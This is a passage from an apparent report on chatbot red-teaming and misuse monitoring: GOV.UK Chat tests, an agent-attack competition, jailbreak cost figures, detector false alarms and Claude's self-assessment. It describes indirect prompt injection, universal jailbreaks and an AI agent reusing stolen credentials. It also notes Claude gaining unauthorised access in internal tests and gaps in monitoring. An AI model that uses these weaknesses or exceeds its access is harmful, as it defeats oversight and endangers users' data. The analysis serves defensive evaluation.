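Manual review could have found some unnoticed jailbreaks, but GDS reviewed only part of the traffic. In its main manual evaluation of the web pilot, it scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, about 4.5% of the total. If five jailbreaks had succeeded unnoticed, a random sample of that size would have had about a 21% chance of including at least one. For the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, half the total, but it chose them from questions within the chatbot's scope, and jailbreak attempts are more likely to fall outside that scope.

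The 508 attempts are still useful evidence that the guardrails stop casual misuse. If one in ten casual attempts had worked, GDS would very probably have noticed.

### The outside assessments of GOV.UK Chat

GDS also had AISI and IT security testers try to break the chatbot. According to the GDS record of October 2025, both found it resilient overall but warned that some attempts might still succeed.

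This is better evidence than the pilots because the testers were trying to succeed and at least some of them were specialists. But GDS doesn't report the number of testers, hours or attempts, or whether the testers had the private prompts. "Overall resilience" could mean that no attack worked, or that a few did and GDS then fixed the faults.

AISI was only partly independent of GDS. GDS notes that both organisations belong to the same government department, and later wrote that it had developed the guardrails in consultation with AISI and other red teams. Speaking for the government in Parliament, Lloyd similarly described AISI and Anthropic as helping both to build the guardrails and to carry out red-teaming. This arrangement has advantages, because testers who know a system well are often better at attacking it, but it also means that some of the people judging the guardrails had helped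 to design them.

None of the published results covers data exfiltration separately. GDS defines a jailbreak broadly, so the 508 attempts may include requests for the system prompt, but GDS publishes no breakdown. It also does not say whether AISI or the security testers tried to extract data. The missing figure matters less than it would for a chatbot with access to customer accounts, because the model can reach little except public pages.

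### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

One large public exercise did measure leaks of confidential information separately. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a competition sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking AI agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

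Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback and could revise their attacks. Automated judges decided most cases, and experts from AISI and its American counterpart heard appeals. The table gives the average success rate as a percentage of sessions.

| What the attacker wanted | All attacks | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 17.1 | 7.8 | 29.8 |
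| A prohibited action | 15.9 | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| Prohibited content | 8.9 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| A harmful change of goal | 7.0 | 7.0 | – |
| Any of these | 12.7 | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Attackers who typed messages directly to the agent obtained confidential information more easily than anything else. Instructions hidden in documents and other outside data were several times more effective than typed messages. An operator whose chatbot reads customers' emails therefore can't rely on a test in which people only typed questions.

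About 62,000 of the competition's 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.4%. The 12.7% in the table is higher because it measures success by session, and a session can contain many attempts. A company could advertise whichever figure suited it.

Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, told Parliament in June 2026 that AISI's study had identified "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". That count is misleading. If a vulnerability means one model failing at one job, there could be at most 968 across the study's 22 models and 44 jobs. The rest of the 62,000 successful attacks exposed the same weaknesses again, many through small variations on a few strategies.

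The simulated jobs also lacked protections that a careful operator would add. In one, an agent acting as a medical clerk could open the records of 100 patients, although its system prompt instructed it to open only the current user's. Software that checked each request against the user's identity would have blocked access to the other 99. The results show how badly models protect private data when there are no other safeguards, but they don't give a leak rate for well-designed services.

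The researchers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per job caused failures in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model, and for most models the rate approached 100% within 10 to 100 attacks. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, these rates apply to someone who starts with a collection of other people's successful attacks, not to an average attacker.

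### How long a model holds out

If every model eventually fails, a red team that reports only success or failure will give them all the same result. The AI Security Institute's findings have become more informative as its testers have begun to report how much effort a jailbreak takes. In May 2024, basic attacks worked on leading chatbots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* still reports vulnerabilities in every system tested, but one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

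*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributes the increase to developers' investment in safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance in AISI's data.

Protection also varies within a single model. Davies describes one that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. An agency that chooses a model because it did well in biological tests may get very little extra protection against fraud advice or abusive language.

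Seven hours of expert work may not remain a barrier if software can do it. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described the institute's red team wearing down an unnamed chatbot's defences with thousands of automated prompts.

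Money may therefore be a better measure than hours. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

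A negative result that includes a dollar figure is much easier to use than one that reports only "no jailbreak found". A council can reasonably assume that nobody will spend $14,000 to make its parking chatbot swear, but a bank can't assume that nobody will spend that much to get into its customers' accounts. The bank would also need a separate test, because FAR.AI measured dangerous assistance and not data theft.

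### Scoring the request and the reply separately

If testers only count successful attacks, a vague hint counts as much as a complete working tool. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a finer-grained method that Scale AI uses to test models for developers, companies and governments.

Graders first score what the user asked for, without seeing the reply. Oathout and colleagues hide the reply because the same prompt looks innocent next to a harmless answer and malicious next to a dangerous one. The graders then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation of an attack must still write the program and find a target, while a user given the finished program needs only the target.

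The two scores together determine the severity of a finding. If the model writes a working program that scans for security weaknesses, Scale AI rates the finding as medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Once the user has named a victim, describing a method is enough for the model to fail.

Graders judge the conversation as a whole, so if three harmless-looking fragments add up to a working tool, they treat the model as having provided the tool. They ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester, and score what the user requested. They also write four versions of each topic that differ in risk, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Refusing a legitimate question counts as a failure, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

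In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models with 1,849 written prompts about cyber misuse. The worst, a model that anyone can download, gave harmful replies to 44% of them. The models available only through their developers all had rates below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. A language model judged the replies. Each prompt was a single message from a fixed test set, so the figures don't measure how the models respond to attackers who adapt or spread a request over a long conversation.

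An operator would need to change the method before using it to rate data leaks. Under Scale AI's rules, an innocent request makes a finding less severe. But if a customer asks where her parcel is and the chatbot gives her a stranger's address, the stranger loses as much privacy as if the customer had asked for the address. The severity of a leak should depend mainly on what the chatbot disclosed and to whom. The operator can still use the score for the request to decide whether to look for an attacker or a software fault.

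### From effort to risk

None of these measures shows how much harm to expect. Seven hours of work might discourage almost all attackers or almost none. Clymer and colleagues connect such measures to expected harm with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, with evidence for each step.

The developer starts by recording how long testers take to get a set of harmful requests answered. It then adds that delay to the time an attacker would need if the assistant had no safeguards:

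time with safeguards = r/Q + E(r)

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, *Q* is the number the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

Suppose a project needs 100 answers and an attacker can use 10 a day. Without safeguards, the attacker needs 10 days. If the red team needed 20 days to get 100 answers past the safeguards, the attacker would need 30 days, 20 to get the answers and 10 to use them. Suppose also that 20 people a year would keep going for 10 days but only 2 would keep going for 30, and that someone who has used all 100 answers has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Counting only the people who get that far, the safeguards reduce the expected number who cause serious harm from 1 a year to 0.1.

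The full model does the same sum over every length of time that people might persist and multiplies the result by the damage from each success. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without an AI assistant, since some attackers would have succeeded anyway, to get the risk that the assistant adds.

Clymer and colleagues also factor in account bans. Banning testers would slow the search for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

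The developer has to maintain the argument after launch because more people will then be looking for weaknesses. Testers keep looking too, and the developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation with invented figures, a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless overnight, but the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a response within a month would have been fast enough.

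The model's weak point is that experts have to estimate how many people will attempt misuse, how long they will persist and how much damage they could do, with little evidence on any of this. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They compensate by making each assumption pessimistic, but recognise that too much pessimism would burden developers with false warnings. The model is still better than an unexplained judgement, because a critic can dispute a particular number and recalculate the risk.

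This argument fits data exfiltration badly because it depends on harm that takes weeks and many requests, which gives the developer time to react. A chatbot can give away a password in one reply. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. For a chatbot with medical records, a safety case would have to rely mainly on permissions, and the red team's main task would be to get past them.

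### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues ask in the title of a 2024 paper whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". The latter is a display of precautions that reassures people without protecting them. Red-teaming can fit that description, since an operator can choose friendly testers, give them a week, keep the method secret and announce that the system proved resilient. The operator can also launch the product whatever the testers find, fixing only the specific fault they report. Clymer and colleagues make a milder complaint, calling existing safeguard tests "a patchwork of evidence" that is hard to connect to real decisions.

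Red-teaming has repeatedly changed what developers build. GDS added its check on finished answers because of what red-teaming had found. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers after further attacks exposed a different weakness in each. Automated tests can't fully replace this work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on them alone may end up with safeguards that suit only a limited set of cases. Red-teaming can also produce unwelcome results, as when FAR.AI found that two leading models could be broken for under $300.

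This reply works well when red-teaming is used to find faults, but less well when it is used to certify safety. Fixing a fault makes a service safer even if the test that found it was badly designed. A clean result can support a claim of safety only if the test was well designed, and readers can't judge that if the operator keeps the design secret.

An operator can reasonably keep its attacks secret and still describe how it tested. FAR.AI's finding about the two stronger models is informative because someone could prove it wrong by finding a universal jailbreak for less than $14,000. GDS could make its finding similarly testable by publishing how many people attacked GOV.UK Chat, for how long, with what access, and whether any of them tried to extract data.

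## Monitoring live use and handling false alarms

A red team can find a chatbot's weaknesses before launch, but only records of live use show how often real users look for those weaknesses and how often the guardrails block harmless requests. An operator has to keep these records and have people review them to learn either rate.

### What happens after a reply

GOV.UK Chat stores each question, its answer and the details of every response the language model gave along the way, according to GDS. These details should help staff work out which check stopped a question, or failed to stop it. In May 2026, GDS described automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems in live use for a person to review. An administration system, open only to the GOV.UK AI team, also highlights malicious use. GDS keeps the conversations for 12 months.

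A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation first has to decide whether the user was trying to manipulate the chatbot. If not, the team may need to loosen a filter. If the user was, the reviewer checks whether the attempt worked and whether the same person has made others. GDS can check for earlier attempts because users sign in, and its privacy notice allows it to use their data to detect, prevent and investigate malicious use.

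Anthropic can take stronger action because it runs the model as well as the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this was appropriate.

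Reviewed conversations can also help improve the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using flagged problems to change the rewards the model receives in training, or to adjust the system prompt of a model already in use. GDS does not train its model, so it has to change the chatbot's instructions, its router or the documents it searches. GDS avoids fixes aimed at single questions because the service covers too many subjects for them to work.

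False alarms are as useful for training as attacks, because they are harmless questions in the public's own words. GovTech had to invent such questions when it trained its off-topic detector before launch. An operator that retrains a classifier only on missed attacks is likely to make the classifier stricter with every update.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts among the 26,508 questions in its two pilots, or 1.9%. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions would raise about 457 true alarms and 260 false ones on these questions, so nearly two in three alarms would be real.

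Attacks may be much rarer once people use the chatbot for everyday business. If only 100 of a million questions were attacks, the same detector would catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, although the detector would be working exactly as well as before. The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are real, is:

precision = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

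Here *a* is the share of questions that are attacks, *t* is the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate.

| Traffic | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 508 attacks in 26,508 questions | 1% | 457 | 260 | 64% |
| 100 attacks in a million | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 attacks in a million | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |

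Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, about five alarms in six would be false. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms per million harmless questions.

Computer security researchers knew about this problem long before chatbots. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, cites Axelsson's paper on the "base-rate fallacy" in detecting network intrusions. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and ignore how rare the event is. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applied the same formula to language models that judge whether a text is subtly manipulative. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, precision was high only when manipulation was common, and it had already fallen sharply when 5% of texts were manipulative. Attacks probably make up less than 5% of requests to a public chatbot.

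### Blocking or reviewing

If an operator blocked every flagged question in the million, it would refuse about 10,000 honest questions to stop 90 attacks, or about 111 for each attack stopped. This is hard to justify for GOV.UK Chat, where a successful attack mostly gives one person an unsuitable answer that they were trying to get. A bank might accept that ratio for requests to move money, especially if refused customers could confirm their identity and continue.

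Review takes staff time instead. At two minutes per alarm, checking the 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones would take 336 hours. At the lower false positive rate, checking all the alarms would take about 20 hours. But a reviewer can't take back a reply, so review suits misuse that builds up over many conversations and does little about a password that the chatbot reveals in a single conversation.

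The operator can both block questions and mark them for review by setting two thresholds. The software might block questions that score above 0.95, and let through those that score between 0.7 and 0.95 but mark them for review. Few honest users would then lose an answer, and staff would still see the doubtful cases. A two-stage cascade like Anthropic's can reduce the number of doubtful cases staff have to read.

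Even rare wrong refusals matter on a public service. Someone who asks about help with rent and gets a warning about misuse may conclude that she isn't entitled to help. A refusal that links to the relevant official page or gives a phone number would do much less harm. Many people will leave without complaining, so the operator also needs to check a random sample of blocked questions to find out how many the chatbot should have answered.

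### Current evidence on over-refusal

A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless questions would be better than many tested recently. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) set several prompt injection detectors to flag 1% of harmless texts, and they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. Even a detector that caught 12.5% would raise about 64 true alarms and 260 false ones on the pilots' questions. The paper concludes that none of the detectors was fit to block texts automatically at a low false positive rate. The test combined collections chosen to be unlike one another, which made it harder than a test on familiar attacks. Some detectors' summary scores still looked good, partly because 88.2% of the texts were attacks.

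The false positive rate in live use may differ from the one the operator chose. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets each detector's threshold using the same harmless texts it uses to measure performance, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. On a live service, the operator has to choose the threshold before the questions arrive. If a 1% rate in testing became 2% in use, a million harmless questions would produce 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

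False alarms are also more common on certain kinds of text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on 872 harmless prompts, collected from outside sources, that resemble attacks. Some contained security vocabulary but no attempt to override instructions, yet detectors scored them as almost certain attacks. A threshold high enough to let these prompts through would also let many attacks through. A shop owner who pastes in official advice about hackers and asks what it means could get a refusal every time.

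*BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, found an even stronger effect when harmless requests were worded like jailbreaks. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of these harmless requests on average. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, so it was mostly reacting to the wording.

Some of those flags would be correct under GDS's broad definition of a jailbreak. Also, few people phrase questions about permits that way, so the 25% is a poor guide to how many ordinary questions a service would refuse. The prompts in *PIDS-Bench* are closer to what an honest user might send.

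In *BELLS-O*, a specialised prompt-injection detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts. But these attacks were static, and an adaptive attacker in Liu and colleagues' test got past PIGuard more than a quarter of the time. *BELLS-O* also found that using a more capable general model as the supervisor reduced false alarms but not missed attacks. Such a model may therefore be most useful for rechecking what another detector has flagged.

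### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has begun having Claude review its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the software adds after each of Claude's replies. Claude responds by stating whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the conversation.

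The method uses little computation because the model has already processed the conversation, which a separate classifier would have to read again from the start. The assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the method.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model working from written instructions. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, which can itself miss harmful conversations or flag harmless ones.

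Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Self-assessment might flag 624 of those 800, or 78%. If all 624 were harmful but self-assessment also missed the 300 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, it would have caught only 62% of the harmful conversations. The test would count any of those 300 that it did flag as false alarms, because the stronger classifier had not flagged them.

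The two systems may also make the same mistakes. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained Claude to assess conversations by having it imitate examples from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarding it for accurate results. A model trained this way will probably learn some of the more capable model's errors, and comparing it with a similar model wouldn't reveal them. To measure accuracy, Anthropic would need people to label a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither system had flagged, though those people would sometimes disagree.

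One experiment suggests that Claude learned more than a list of forbidden subjects. After researchers removed examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud in the test, according to 凤凰网. More capable models also caught more misuse. Across four model sizes, the share rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false positive rate. The 96% probably comes from a different test than Fable 5's 78%.

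O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a model that a jailbreak has persuaded to cooperate is poorly placed to report it. A separate moderation model may understand less of the conversation, but it has not already been persuaded by the attacker's story. Text in the conversation could also influence the assessment, since Claude reads both together.

The objection is serious, but a model that answers a harmful request may still have recognised it as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a lack of "metacognitive coherence" in leading models, meaning they may answer a question they would judge harmful if asked. Asking the model directly about safety gives it another chance to notice the harm, and by then it can also see its own answer. The best evidence on O’Shei's point would be the share of misuse caught in conversations where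 Claude had complied. The 78% seems to include requests that Claude refused, which are easier to catch because the model had already recognised the problem.

Anthropic's own test with attackers gives the objection some support. Using self-assessment to block replies reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers could learn from the refusals, so Anthropic runs the assessments in the background. Without a refusal, attackers don't know that an attempt has been flagged, but they still get the harmful answer.

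This makes self-assessment a reasonable extra layer, which is how Anthropic uses it, but it would be a poor replacement for separate classifiers. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-checks with fixed controls that a model can't bypass.

### Misuse spread over many conversations

Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask either question, but together they could be signs of a planned attack.

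Combining results across an account's conversations also helps with false alarms. Suppose 100,000 accounts each have 20 conversations a day, ten of the accounts belong to attackers, and a detector flags 1% of harmless conversations. Reviewing every flag would mean reading about 20,000 harmless conversations a day. But if the false alarms are independent, only 0.1% of ordinary accounts will have three or more in a day, so reviewing only accounts with at least three flags would mean checking about 100 innocent ones. An attacker with 20 harmful conversations that day would almost certainly have three or more flags, even if the detector caught just half of those conversations.

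The calculation is too optimistic about people with unusual jobs. A fraud investigator may set off the detector every day for the same innocent reason, so a reviewer has to read some of the conversations before closing an account. The calculation also misses an attacker who makes one request from each of 20 accounts. Anthropic groups its flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team, according to 凤凰网.

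Connecting conversations in this way requires storing them. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps, but many business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed their conversations and then discarded them. On 9 June 2026, it introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for these customers. Companies in regulated industries found the new policy difficult because rules may restrict who can see legal papers or medical reports.

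Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise in which the customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer's own staff for review, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything.

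Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system's public beta began in November. When the system detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies and can go straight into the customer's existing security software. As an example of the misuse it is meant to catch, Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

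The arrangement works well against a rogue employee or a thief using a company's login, because the company has a strong reason to act on the flag, but it works badly if the company itself is the attacker. Anthropic limits the service to eligible organisations, which should make that less likely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the queue of alerts. If a company left the queue unread, it would not respond to the misuse that had been flagged.

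### Privacy and detection

GDS already has much of what these companies wanted, since it keeps GOV.UK Chat's conversations in its own cloud accounts and its own team reviews them. But the chatbot's users are members of the public, not GDS employees. They consent to the processing, and can ask GDS to give them a copy of their data or, in some circumstances, to erase it.

Keeping conversations longer makes it easier to recognise a slow attack. Two related requests made 40 days apart would not appear together in a 30-day window, but they would in GDS's 12-month record. However, a longer record exposes more people if someone breaks in, and chatbot operators have often failed to protect their logs. For a chatbot that can do no harm beyond giving bad answers, a year of full conversations seems a lot to keep for security alone. GDS also uses its data for research, and says it keeps analytical data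 for 12 months because it needs to study the service over a long period.

Monitoring may also put off honest users. GDS will share data where the law requires it, for example under a court order or to prevent fraud. Someone who has claimed too much in benefits and wants to correct it might be afraid to ask a chatbot that links the question to her government login. She may be safer asking than staying silent, but the privacy notice does little to reassure her of that.

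An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping the results of its checks longer than the conversations. Anthropic may keep the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero retention agreements. With the results alone, staff can count alarms and notice an account with many of them, but they can't check whether an alarm was right or run a better detector on old conversations. Keeping the full text for a month and the results for a year would let staff do both during the first month.

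The public cannot easily judge whether monitoring is worth the loss of privacy, because without independent tests people know what data an operator keeps but not how much misuse it catches by keeping it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* notes that outside researchers have no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems, and recommends studying how robust such systems are.

### Real frequency, new patterns and missed attacks

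No red team could have told GDS that about 2% of its pilot users' questions would be jailbreak attempts, because a red team attacks all the time. Live monitoring can provide that sort of figure, and if the operator knows its detector's error rates it can correct the count for them:

estimated share of attacks = (share of questions flagged − f) / (t − f)

In the pilot example, the detector flagged 717 of 26,508 questions, or 2.7%. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by 0.89 gives 1.9%, which is the actual share of attacks. The method is much less reliable when attacks are rare. If a million questions included 100 attacks, an operator that assumed a false positive rate of 0.9% when it was actually 1% would estimate about 1,200 attacks.

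Monitoring also reveals methods that testers haven't thought of. The agent that passed tasks to other agents and saved stolen credentials is one example, and developers can now add similar cases to their tests. But a new method appears in the statistics only if a detector flags it or a person happens to read the conversation.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations helps find common failures but not rare ones. If a detector misses ten attacks in a million questions, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of the unflagged questions has about a 1% chance of seeing one. The reviewer would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* limit on GOV.UK Chat's success rate.

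Some conversations never reach the detector. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. These weren't public chats, but a similar gap on a public service would make its monitoring figures misleadingly low. An operator can look for such gaps by sending harmless test messages through every route into the service and checking that each one triggers an alarm.

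Searches of old records can miss cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of internal tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

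Detectors that are running normally can still miss very large amounts of misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reported that in one investigation, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.
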